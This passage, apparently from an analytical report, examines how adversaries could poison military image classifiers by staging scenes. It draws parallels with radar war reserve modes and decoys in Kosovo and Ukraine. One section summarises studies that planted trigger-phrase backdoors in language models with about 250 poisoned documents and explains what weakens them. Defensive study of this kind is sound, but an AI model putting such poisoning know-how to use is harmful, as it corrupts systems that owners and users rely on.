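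Weight decay probably does much less against an army that controls most of a class's examples, because the penalty suppresses features that few examples support. Yang and colleagues were interested in rare cues, but their equations hold for any share. With the same numbers and the cue in 90% of the target class, as in the launcher example, a launcher without the cue scores −0.52 instead of the +0.5 it would score if nobody had staged anything, and the learner puts it in the wrong class. With the weight decay penalty of 0.9, it scores slightly worse, at −0.56. If only 0.4% of the class had the cue, the launcher would score almost exactly +0.5 even without weight decay.

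### Poisoned documents in language models

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal practice.

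The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to create a backdoor that would make the finished model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

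Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At every size, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. They also fitted a curve for a different backdoor in Llama 3.1, on which making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number needed for 80% success only from about 30 to about 34. The owner's choice of learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, had a larger effect. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90.

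The clean text probably gave so little protection because it never contained the trigger. A model trained on a million extra pages about cooking can still learn that a particular nonsense phrase comes before gibberish. Similarly, adding 50,000 pictures of empty farmland to the launcher dataset would halve its poisoned share but leave the link between trailers and launchers mostly unchanged. Pictures of launchers without trailers would weaken that link.

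Later work supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples but not any particular threshold. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors in a model that operates software tools, found that none took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples were 49% of the data. The count seems to matter for specific backdoors rather than for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much a language model's overall quality falls as the share of corrupted text increases, and found that the loss followed a power law in that share.

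In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) looked for a mathematical reason why poisoning a small share of the data can be enough. They related the trigger strength an attacker needs to the fraction π of one class that is poisoned. In a model with fixed features, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. In a simple model that learns its own features, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Attackers had the same advantage against networks that learn features in the paper's small image experiments. This is consistent with the billboard experiment, in which the attack grew stronger as more of the network was retrained. But Seddik and Seddik's attacker also changes the labels, which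 a staging side can't do directly.

### From text to imagery

Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Carrying it over to reconnaissance images requires several further assumptions.

A text trigger is the same string of characters every time, but a trailer covers different pixels in every picture. In Yang and colleagues' linear model, that kind of variation greatly raises the number of examples needed. Souly and colleagues' trigger was a phrase that almost never appears in ordinary text, while trailers are common. Their attacker also wrote the whole poisoned document, including the response the model should learn, whereas a side that stages a scene controls only the scene.

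Like most of the image experiments, the text experiments tested what happens when a cue appears, not when a familiar one is missing. According to the Bayes calculation, the effect of a missing cue depends on what share of the class has that cue.

Image experiments have generally needed larger shares. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested several digital attacks on a common type of image network and reported that poisoning less than 1% of the training set generally failed. Even at 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, some attacks succeeded only about 40% to 70% of the time. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tested models that take both pictures and text, image triggers that worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%.

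These results show that the figure of 250 can't safely be applied to images. They don't rule out that some fixed number of poisoned images would be enough however large the dataset is, because neither experiment held the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones. There appears to be no published measurement of how many staged pictures or sites an army would need to poison real reconnaissance data.

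### What raises the requirement

Without such a measurement, the launcher example is still useful for comparing the things that would make staging harder.

Pictures of the target without the cue weaken the poisoning most. Suppose the collecting side obtains 450 more launcher pictures with no trailer, perhaps from an export customer or an exercise away from the garrisons. Among pictures that look like a launcher but have no trailer, the share of real launchers then rises from 17% (40 of 236) to 67% (400 of 596). Even 100 new pictures would raise it to 38%. The collecting side can benefit without knowing about the trailers, as long as it looks for launchers outside their usual yards.

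Augmentation, or training on altered copies of each picture, can produce some of this variety. A random crop that cuts off the trailer but keeps the launcher works much like a new picture of a launcher alone. If crops removed the trailer from half of all views, the launcher without a trailer would get about 53% instead of 17%. Milder changes, such as shifting or mirroring a garrison photograph, do less because they usually leave the trailer next to the launcher. Yang and colleagues shifted their CIFAR-10 images by up to four pixels and mirrored half of them at random, and the networks still learned the speckle patterns.

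Near-duplicate frames make 450 pictures worth fewer than they appear. Survey statisticians use a formula for this when they sample people in clusters, such as several from each household:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of pictures, m is the number from each site, and ρ is how alike pictures from the same site are, from 0 (no more alike than pictures from different sites) to 1 (identical). With 450 pictures, 90 from each of five garrisons, ρ = 0.1 gives about 45 effective pictures, ρ = 0.5 gives about 10, and ρ = 1 gives 5. The formula applies to averages in surveys, so it is only a rough analogy for a neural network.

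Results from Souly and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the set of examples a model processes before adjusting its weights, the attack needed more samples in total. They suggest that the model has to adjust its weights on poisoned data a certain number of times, so putting many samples in one batch partly wastes them. They consider such dense batches unrealistic for text, but a drone circling over one yard could easily produce hundreds of similar frames.

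However, duplicates don't necessarily protect the collecting side. If it has only five independent scenes of the trailer, it also has only about five of the launcher, so the network has less chance to learn from other data what the vehicle looks like. Staging a few sites can also do harm. In the billboard experiment, staging three of 37 traffic lights lowered accuracy across the whole simulated town.

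If the collecting side drops repeated scenes by keeping one picture from each garrison each week, it removes launchers with and without trailers at the same rate, so the trailer is still in about 90% of the smaller class. A program that discards similar pictures and keeps unusual ones would help more, because a launcher without its trailer is unusual. Suppose it keeps all 50 of those pictures and only 50 of the 450 with trailers. The model still gives a launcher without a trailer a 17% probability of being a launcher, because the data contains as many lookalikes as before. If the engineers then repeat the remaining launcher pictures five times to restore the original weight of the class, that probability rises to 51%.

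The staging side must control more data when the collecting side also uses sensors that miss the cue or record it differently. A painted star may be obvious in a daylight photograph, but a thin layer of paint barely changes a radar echo. A metal trailer would appear in both but look different in each, so a network trained on radar images has to learn it separately. The staging side would need enough scenes in every type of imagery that the collecting side uses. Otherwise, a radar model might report the launcher that the daylight model missed, and the disagreement could prompt someone to investigate.

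Retraining can also weaken a planted association, though the evidence is mixed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor in Llama 3.1. About 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, when Yang and colleagues took image networks that had learned a speckle pattern and trained them again for just as long without the marked images, the spurious scores hardly changed. A collecting side that discovers the trailers and deletes the staged pictures may therefore have to train a new model from scratch, with only 50 launcher pictures left after deleting 90% of the class.

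## Radar war reserve modes and misleading peacetime emissions

Armed forces have recorded each other's radars since the Second World War, whereas training models on drone and satellite images is fairly recent. Radar crews have long known that an enemy may record anything they transmit in peacetime. Electronic warfare is therefore a sensible place to look for precedents for staging.

### From an intercepted pulse to a named radar

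The echo a radar receives from an aircraft weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out on its way back. A receiver on the aircraft picks up the pulse after only the outward trip, so the signal it receives weakens with the square of distance. At ten times the distance, the echo is 10,000 times weaker, but the pulse at the aircraft is only 100 times weaker, so an aircraft can usually detect a radar long before the radar detects it.

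*Reading — Electromagnetic Support*, a set of teaching notes from the US Air Force Academy, distinguishes electronic intelligence (ELINT) from electromagnetic support. ELINT collects full detail on every emitter that can be found, including those not yet used in combat, to build a library of signatures. Electromagnetic support depends on that library and collects just enough to tell a crew which radar is pointing at them now.

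The crew's radar warning receiver measures the frequency, width, arrival time and direction of each pulse. Two successive pulses from the same radar also give the pulse repetition interval, the time between them, which USAFA describes as the most diagnostic number. The interval is informative partly because a simple radar has to wait for its echo before sending the next pulse. An interval t therefore lets it measure range without ambiguity only out to ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An interval of 1 millisecond allows 150 km, and 0.1 milliseconds allows 15 km. If a radar's interval drops from 1 to 0.1 milliseconds while its beam stays on the aircraft, it has probably stopped searching and started tracking.

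Pulses from every radar in view arrive mixed together. The receiver's processor groups those that share a frequency, direction and width, works out the interval for each group, and compares the result with the library. GlobalSpec's *ELINT*, a textbook chapter, describes identification as a comparison with the limits expected for each type of emitter, so an entry is essentially a set of ranges. A tiny invented library might look like this:

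| Entry | Frequency (GHz) | Interval (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal radar, searching | 2.9–3.1 | 1.8–2.2 |
| Missile radar, searching | 9.8–10.2 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Missile radar, tracking | 9.8–10.2 | 0.09–0.11 |

A 10 GHz signal with a 1-millisecond interval matches the missile radar's search mode, but the same signal with a 0.5-millisecond interval has no match.

Much of this work in the United States goes through one database. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), an instruction to its own staff, an intelligence centre merged ELINT from the National Security Agency with data from other analysts. The merged data went into warning receivers, jammers, training simulators and mission plans. People still interpret much of the data by hand. SRC, a defence contractor, says that programmers in different laboratories can interpret the same threat data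 differently, so systems may react in unexpected ways. SRC presumably has a commercial interest in the problem, but its description suggests that errors can enter a library without enemy deception.

### What an enemy does not know, and what it gets wrong

American joint doctrine defines wartime reserve modes, usually called war reserve modes, as characteristics and operating procedures of military systems that are more useful if they remain "unknown to, or misunderstood by, opposing commanders" until they are used. The definition covers sensors, radios, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures. According to the doctrine, an enemy who knew about the modes in advance could exploit or neutralise them, so militaries hold them back for war or an emergency. A reserve mode might be a frequency or a pulse pattern that a radar never uses during exercises.

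An unknown signal and a misunderstood one cause different problems for the listener. Suppose the missile radar in the invented library can also track with an interval of 0.5 milliseconds, but its crews have never transmitted that way, so the library has no entry for that mode. When they use it in war, the warning receiver reports an unknown emitter at 10 GHz. The aircrew can't identify it and may have no technique for jamming it, but they have a warning and can treat anything unknown as hostile.

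The owner of a missile radar could also plant an error in the receiver's library by running coastal radars for years at 10 GHz with a 0.5-millisecond pulse interval. The library would then list those settings as a coastal radar. If the missile radar switched to the same settings in war, the receiver would report a coastal radar, and the aircrew might fly on. This misidentification could easily be more dangerous than a failure to identify the radar at all.

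Poisoning, in the strict sense, requires planting an error in the data. Withholding a radar mode does not do this, because it leaves no recordings of that mode to learn from. The false coastal radar is poisoning only if a model, rather than an analyst, learns from the intercepts.

An error of this kind would be hard to catch by checking individual records. Under American procedures, analysts who find a changed signal first rule out a collection fault, then decide whether it reflects a real change in the system or a probable malfunction. Records of the coastal radars would pass these checks because the radars really did transmit those pulses, even though it would be wrong to expect them to transmit nothing else.

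Predictions may also fill some of the gaps in a library, so it can contain modes that nobody has intercepted. The U.S. Air Force instruction had the National Air Intelligence Center predict the full capabilities of threat systems on request, including their reserve modes, and report the predictions through the same database as other information. A radar's owner could try to distort those predictions, much as Jacob Simpson proposed misleading the people who write an enemy's simulations, but this would again be deception of analysts.

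Withholding a mode also has disadvantages for its owner. Crews can't practise with it in the open, and its faults may go unnoticed until they need it.

### The SA-6 in October 1973

The usual example of a damaging intelligence gap is the SA-6, a Soviet mobile air-defence missile that Egypt and Syria used against Israeli aircraft in October 1973. Outsiders knew the missile existed because the Soviet Union had shown it at a Moscow parade in 1967, but they knew much less about its radar. Israel's warning receivers and jammers mainly suited the older SA-2 and SA-3, which relied on radar pulses, whereas the SA-6 homed on the reflection of a continuous beam. Israeli crews often had no usable warning of the SA-6 and no effective way to jam it.

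Israel lost roughly 100 aircraft in less than three weeks. Anti-aircraft guns and other missiles caused many of those losses, so the total doesn't measure the effect of the unfamiliar radar. Israel adapted during the war by changing its tactics and using more chaff, strips of metal that aircraft drop to confuse radars.

The SA-6 case is good evidence that a gap in a signature library can do serious harm, but weak evidence about reserve modes. The continuous beam was simply how the SA-6 worked, and an air force that has never faced a new weapon will know little about its signals whether or not the owner hides them. The case is no evidence for planted errors, since nothing in the public record suggests that Soviet, Egyptian or Syrian crews transmitted false parameters before the war.

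### Reflectors on stealth aircraft

In peacetime, American F-22 and F-35 fighters often fly with small radar reflectors attached, and many photographs show them. The reflectors let air traffic controllers see the aircraft and prevent anyone nearby with a radar from measuring how little the aircraft would reflect without them.

A common design is the Luneburg lens, a ball that bends incoming radar waves to a point on its far side, where a metal cap sends them back the way they came. An object's radar cross-section is the cross-sectional area of a large metal sphere that would return an equally strong echo. For an ideal lens of radius r and a radar of wavelength λ, it is

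σ = 4π³r⁴/λ²

A lens 10 centimetres across has a radar cross-section of about 0.86 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. If the bare aircraft had a hypothetical cross-section of 0.001 square metres, the lens would make the echo about 860 times stronger. Detection range grows with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a radar could detect the aircraft from 5.4 times as far away.

The reflector is much closer to the water trailer than the SA-6 is. It appears with the aircraft in peacetime, is not part of its fighting equipment, and can be removed by the ground crew before a war. If another country trained a classifier on radar tracks from peacetime flights, every "F-35" label could be correct and the model would still learn an echo that disappears in combat.

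Fitting radar reflectors is a well-documented practice, and it shows that an air force can cheaply keep a false signature on a weapon for years. Any effect on an enemy's model is not well documented. An adversary can see the reflectors in photographs, so its engineers know that the recorded echoes are misleading and can leave them out or correct for them with simulations. Air traffic safety is also reason enough for the United States to fit reflectors, even if it has no intention of corrupting a training set.

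### Deliberately false emissions

There is little evidence of false emissions in peacetime. American doctrine covers the general idea under "manipulative" electromagnetic deception, which includes giving hostile listeners misleading signs through one's own emissions. However, there appears to be no well-documented public case of a force transmitting false radar parameters so that an enemy would store them in a signature library.

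The better-documented cases come from wartime and concern radio traffic. In the spring of 1944, as part of the Fortitude deception, Allied operators in Britain simulated the communications of fictitious army formations. German intelligence came to believe that the Allies had many divisions that were in fact imaginary, and still believed in some of them after the Normandy landings. This is a useful precedent because the deception planted an error in a stored reference. But human analysts held the false belief, and postwar study of the German records attributed it mostly to double agents and less to the radio traffic.

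Secrecy could explain the lack of a radar case, as it could for staged pictures.

### When to use a surprise that works once

A crew that switches to a reserve mode gives the enemy a chance to record it, so commanders have to decide which emergency justifies using it. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, treated this as the same problem that arises with double agents, broken codes and new weapons, since using any of them risks revealing it. His list of resources for surprise also includes sudden changes in standard operating procedures. A garrison that suddenly stops parking a trailer beside its launcher, after always doing so, would fit this category.

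A dice game in his article illustrates the choice. On each turn, the player rolls a die and can either collect twice the number shown, which ends the game, or pay the number shown and roll again. Taking the first roll earns 7 on average. Waiting for at least a three earns 8.25, the highest possible average. Waiting for a six loses 3 on average, because the player usually pays for several lower rolls first.

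A secret can also come out while its owner waits. Suppose each year brings one crisis worth between 1 and 6, all equally likely, and an unused secret survives to the next year with probability q. The owner uses it in the first crisis worth at least T, after which it has no further value. Let p be the chance that a crisis reaches T, and m the average worth of the crises that do. The value V of holding the secret is then

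V = pm + (1 − p)qV, so V = pm / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The first term covers using the secret this year. The second covers waiting, which leaves the owner in the same position next year if the secret survives. With T = 5, p is 1/3 and m is 5.5, so at q = 0.9 the value is 1.83/0.4, or 4.58.

| Use it in the first crisis worth at least | Value if q = 0.9 | Value if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
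| 2 | 3.92 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.71 |

An owner whose secret is fairly safe should wait for a crisis worth 5, but one who expects a 50% chance of losing it each year should use it in almost any crisis.

Real stakes vary much more than the rolls of a die. Suppose that in 19 years out of 20 there is an incident worth 1, and in the other there is a war worth 100. Using the reserve mode at the first opportunity is worth 5.95 on average. Keeping it for the war is worth 34.5 if the secret has a 90% chance of surviving each year, and still 9.5 if it has only a 50% chance. An air force that has monitored a rival through many minor incidents therefore hasn't learned much about what the rival will transmit in a major war.

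Axelrod also inferred that better observation may increase the potential for surprise and deception. This could happen because a listener with thousands of consistent recordings forms firmer expectations than a listener with ten. Axelrod (2014) later adapted the model to cyber weapons and pointed out that defenders can also use it to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker will use such a weapon.

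The model assumes that one use destroys the value of the secret. In practice, a mode may keep working until the enemy notices and responds. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, draws on the contest between radars and jammers in the Second World War, in which speed of correction mattered most. For a modern AI system under attack, it estimates days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to distribute a software update, and weeks to train people in new procedures. The time to detect the attack was highly variable and depended on luck, statistical alerts and how often someone made spot checks. The report studied evasion, but the enemy would have to go through the same steps to correct a planted association.

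Staging also differs from the secrets in the model because the side that did it may have no secret to use. A commander knows whether his radar has a reserve mode, but not whether the enemy's model ever learned about the trailers. If there is only a 30% chance that it did, every value in the table falls to 30% of what it was. The best threshold stays the same, but a war plan that depends on the trick becomes much riskier.

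### Transmitters that mislead a learner

Radio engineers have studied attacks closer to staging, in which the target is a learning system in a cognitive radio. Such a radio listens to a shared band and transmits when it predicts that a channel is idle. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (Shi, Erpek and Sagduyu, 2019) describes an evasion attack, despite its title, on a radio that makes this prediction with a neural network. The adversary trains a second network to predict when the radio's transmissions will succeed. It then transmits while the radio is listening, so an idle channel looks busy and the radio stays silent when it could have sent data.

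Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, extended the attack to training. If the radio uses its measurement of the false signal only to decide whether to transmit, the attack is evasion. If the radio also retrains on that measurement, its later decisions go wrong as well. They call this a causative attack. They found that both attacks substantially reduced the radio's throughput, the amount of data it delivered.

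The attacks also used less energy than ordinary jamming and were harder to detect, because the adversary transmitted only during the short listening period. For example, if a radio listened for 1 millisecond and then sent data for 9, the adversary would need to transmit for only a ninth as long as someone jamming the data.

In the causative attack, as in staging but unlike in most of the image experiments, the adversary never edits a stored file. It transmits real signals, which the victim records and trains on. The attack therefore meets the access condition for poisoning by staging. It also meets the other two conditions, because the adversary wants the retraining to go wrong.

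The radio still differs greatly from a signature library. It records signals and retrains its model automatically, with no analyst in between. An attacker can also listen for the radio's next transmission and learn almost at once whether the attack is working. A radar crew transmitting false parameters to mislead a foreign intelligence agency might wait years and never find out. The attack also reduces how much data the radio sends, whereas a side staging radar emissions would want a model to misidentify a weapon.

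A related line of theory concerns radars that hide their priorities. A cognitive radar adjusts itself to get the best result from limited resources, so an observer who records enough of its choices may be able to work out what it values. The radar can resist by deliberately making slightly worse choices. Suppose it divides 100 pulses between a near aircraft and a far one, and the benefit is

0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln(100 − x)

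where x is the number of pulses sent to the near aircraft. The best choice is x = 80, and an observer who sees an 80–20 split can infer the weights 0.8 and 0.2. If the radar uses a 70–30 split in peacetime, the observer infers 0.7 and 0.3, and the radar performs as well as it would have with 97.5 pulses divided in the best way. With a 60–40 split, it performs as though it had about 91.

Small deviations reduce the benefit only slightly because it is nearly flat near its maximum. The loss grows with the square of the deviation, while the observer's error grows in direct proportion to it. In peacetime the loss could be smaller still, since no one is attacking. However, the example assumes the observer doesn't suspect deception, and one who did would infer less from the radar's choices.

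### Vehicles missing from a partial library

A gap and an error are clearly different in an explicit library, but the difference is less clear in a trained network. Besides the background tests on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, Shaya tested how a network handles a vehicle that is missing from part of its training data.

The experiment depends on depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar is aimed. Changing the angle changes the vehicle's shadow and its brightest points. Networks trained on the 40 civilian vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR became less accurate as the angle of the test images got further from the nearest training angle. Their average accuracy was 57% at a difference of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

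Shaya then simulated an incomplete library. For ten of the 40 vehicle types, he withheld all training pictures from the test angle, so the network trained on 230 pictures of each type from another angle. For each of the other 30 types, it trained on 115 pictures from each of the two angles. He did this for each of four groups of ten in turn, so that every type was missing once, and compared the results with those of networks trained without any pictures from the test angle.

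| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when no type had pictures at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 had them | Share of missing types' pictures given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding pictures of other vehicles at the test angle made the missing types harder to recognise, even though the missing types had the same number of training pictures in both conditions. With the 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and to 2.7% in the worst single run. The network labelled 89.5% of their pictures as a vehicle it had seen at that angle, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

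Shaya suggests that the network used how images look at a given angle as a cue. This fits the earlier Bayes calculation. None of the missing types appeared at 60 degrees in training, so a model that learned that collection perfectly would give them zero probability at that angle, however closely an image resembled one of them.

A force that keeps a vehicle out of sight from certain directions could therefore cause the network to misidentify it, as well as fail to identify it. The collecting side would make the problem worse by photographing everything else thoroughly. It would also have little reason to worry, since the network scored 68.6% at 60 degrees on the vehicles it had seen there. This isn't poisoning in the strict sense, because the hiding side added nothing misleading to the training data, but the result for the collecting side can be much the same.

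The size of the effect depends heavily on the gap between angles. At 15 degrees the missing types lost only 2.4 points, and a force could seldom keep a vehicle hidden from every angle within 45 degrees of the one that matters. The experiment also covered only three pairs of angles and one network. Shaya describes the errors as confident, but he reports only accuracies and the share of pictures assigned to each group of types. The network had to choose one of 40 names, so the test couldn't show what a system with an "unknown" option would do.

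Shaya recommends a fairly simple precaution for angles. The operator knows the angle of each picture, so software can calculate how far it is from the nearest angle in the training pictures of each candidate vehicle and send doubtful cases to an analyst. The listener can't do a similar calculation for a reserve mode, because they don't know which settings the radar has in reserve.

### Where the comparison holds

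A radar library and a network trained on reconnaissance pictures both depend on what the other side chose to show in peacetime, so accurate records can support false expectations about war. Tests against more peacetime records won't reveal the problem, and the first clear sign of it may be a lost aircraft or an undetected launcher. War reserve modes also show that forces plan their peacetime behaviour around what an enemy may be recording, which is one requirement for staging.

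Radar libraries and networks trained on images differ in which features they use. Analysts decided that a library should record frequency, interval, pulse width and scan rate, so a radar's surroundings, such as a water trailer, can't enter it by accident. A network may use anything in the picture. But a radar's owner can easily change the few characteristics a library records, often with software alone, whereas a launcher's owner can't easily give it a different set of missile tubes.

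Misleading an analyst may also take less evidence than misleading a network. An analyst might create a library entry from a handful of good intercepts, so a short period of misleading emissions could be enough if it convinced someone who knows how radars work and what that kind of transmitter is for. A network has no such knowledge, so the emissions would not need to be plausible in that way, but it generally needs many examples before it will rely on a cue.

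A library is usually easier to repair than a trained model. An engineer who discovers that the coastal radar's settings also belong to a missile radar can add a row without changing the others. Retraining, by contrast, did little to remove the speckle patterns that Yang and colleagues had planted. Zhang and colleagues considered it often trivial to update a model against one specific attack once someone has detected it, but that may be true only of evasion.

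Much of this difference would disappear if an air force replaced the parameter ranges in its warning receivers with a classifier trained on raw intercepts. The classifier could learn patterns that no analyst had chosen, including anything the enemy's radars always did in peacetime exercises. Unless its designers gave it a way to reject unfamiliar signals, it would also have to label a reserve mode as one of the radars in its training data.

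## Wrong labels from deceived analysts and model-assisted annotation

The pictures of the launcher and its water trailer are all labelled correctly. The side staging the scene can also try to produce false labels by displaying a decoy that an analyst will mistake for a launcher. An inflatable launcher in a garrison yard then enters the dataset labelled as a real one.

The trailer doesn't have to fool anyone, but it must appear beside nearly every launcher in the collection before the staging side can hide a launcher by leaving the trailer behind. With the inflatable, the staging side needn't control what the other launcher pictures show, but it must fool whoever labels the picture. The collecting side can correct that label once it learns the truth, whereas clean-label poisoning leaves it no wrong label to correct.

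An inflatable decoy labelled "launcher" trains the model to report launchers that aren't there. It does little to hide real launchers, because the model still learns those from their own pictures. To make the model miss launchers, the deceiving side would need labellers to make the opposite mistake, such as labelling a disguised launcher as a truck.

The inflatable also has to fool labellers while differing from the real vehicle in some way, perhaps a seam, that a model trained on correct labels could have learned to use. If no sensor could tell the two apart, any model that recognises launchers would report the inflatable, whatever labels the model had trained on. The wrong label would add nothing, and the inflatable would just be a decoy. If the inflatable were so crude that every labeller saw through it, it would enter the dataset labelled as a decoy and improve the next model. The range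 of quality that works depends on the sensor, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### A hundred wrong labels

Suppose 20,000 of the collecting side's 50,000 pictures show trucks, and tired labellers mark 100 of those trucks "launcher" at random. A model that matches the shares of labels in its training data would give a truck a 0.5% probability of being a launcher, a difference nobody would notice.

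Now suppose that the labellers make no careless mistakes, but that 100 other pictures show inflatables and all of them get the label "launcher". The number of wrong labels is the same, but the model now gives an inflatable a probability close to 100% of being a launcher. This is because the training data contains no correctly labelled inflatables to counteract the wrong labels, whereas in the first case there were 199 correctly labelled trucks for every mislabelled one.

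Testing hides the second kind of error. If the engineers set aside a random fifth of the collection for testing, the test set contains about 20 inflatables, also labelled "launcher". A model that mistakes them for launchers is scored as correct on all 20, and recognising them as inflatables would lower its score.

Random labelling errors can do harm, especially in a small class. If labellers marked 100 of the 500 real launchers "truck" at random, the model's probability for "launcher" could fall to about 80%. "Launcher" would still be the most likely label, but a detector with a 90% threshold would not report it.

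Well-known datasets contain a fair number of wrong labels even without an enemy's interference. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting or removing these labels did not change how models ranked, which suggests that a few percent of mostly accidental errors does limited harm to comparisons between models. The 3.3% excludes any picture that fools both the algorithm and the people checking it, as a convincing decoy would.

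The usual remedy for careless labelling is to ask several people. If three labellers each err independently on one picture in ten, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of the pictures. But if one picture in ten shows a decoy that would fool anyone, all three err on the same pictures, and the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labelling by people and AI together, warns that conventional methods assume independent judgements, so they treat agreement from a shared bias as strong evidence and accept the wrong label. The shared cues it lists, such as the length of a response, come mainly from judging text. The problem is probably worse with decoys, because someone has designed the cue to mislead everybody in the same direction. One option *JABER* considers is to leave a doubtful item unresolved, which would at least keep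 a suspected decoy from becoming a confidently labelled training example.

### Kosovo's tanks

The most closely examined figures on decoys and trained observers come from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Aircrews attacked Serbian tanks, troop carriers and artillery in Kosovo, and the Serbs put out dummies. According to Breaking Defense, they added pans of warm water to some dummies to fool infrared sensors. A NATO pilot recalled in a 2019 NDU Press article that the decoys multiplied as the war went on.

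After the war, NATO investigated its pilots' claims. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) reported NATO's conclusions about 181 claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns.

| NATO's finding | Claimed hits |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Supported by other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

Decoys made up nine of the 181 claims, or 5%. Without the duplicates and unconfirmed claims, they made up nine of 102, or about 9%. If only a wreck on the ground counts as proof of a tank, there were nine decoys and 26 tanks, so about a quarter of the targets were decoys. That last figure is probably too high, because the Serbs had good reason to haul away damaged tanks but little reason to collect broken decoys.

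The 5% could easily be too low, however. NATO accepted a claim if one other source supported the pilot's report, and Castle lists cockpit video and pictures taken after the strike among those sources. These images can confirm a hit, but a good decoy looks like a tank in them too. The Los Angeles Times (July 1999) wrote that many of the tanks supposedly damaged were decoys made of wood and plastic sheeting, which is hard to reconcile with a total of nine.

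The totals differ enormously depending on who was counting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) set four of them side by side.

| Who counted | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
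| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Rebecca Grant, who wrote *True Blue*, had been a consultant to the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. She defended NATO's count as rigorous and gave a figure of 25 decoys of all types against 1,102 validated strikes. The Serbian general who reported 13 lost tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, so his figures are no more reliable. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explained that Newsweek's numbers came from a working draft by a NATO team that had examined the ground in July. By then the Serbs had had weeks to clear it. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) put the team's total at 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had confirmed at the end of the war. A letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine defending Newsweek's account said that NATO's investigators could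 make a case for only 77 tanks and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate kills.

Most of this dispute is about missing wrecks and double counting rather than decoys. The decoy figures are also not labelling error rates, because they include the dummies that pilots bombed but not the ones they recognised and left alone. Pilots have to judge quickly, from a height and possibly under fire, while a labeller can enlarge the image and compare it with last month's. If the same launcher is in exactly the same place in both, it may be a decoy. But some of Maven's early labellers were online workers doing small tasks, and they may never have seen a tank. Kosovo is good evidence that decoys fool trained people using several kinds of sensor, but the error rate for labellers could be well above or below 5%.

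### Wooden launchers in Ukraine

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, relaying The Washington Post, reported that the copies could look the same as real launchers through a Russian drone's camera. The drones passed the copies' positions to ships in the Black Sea. An anonymous senior Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks.

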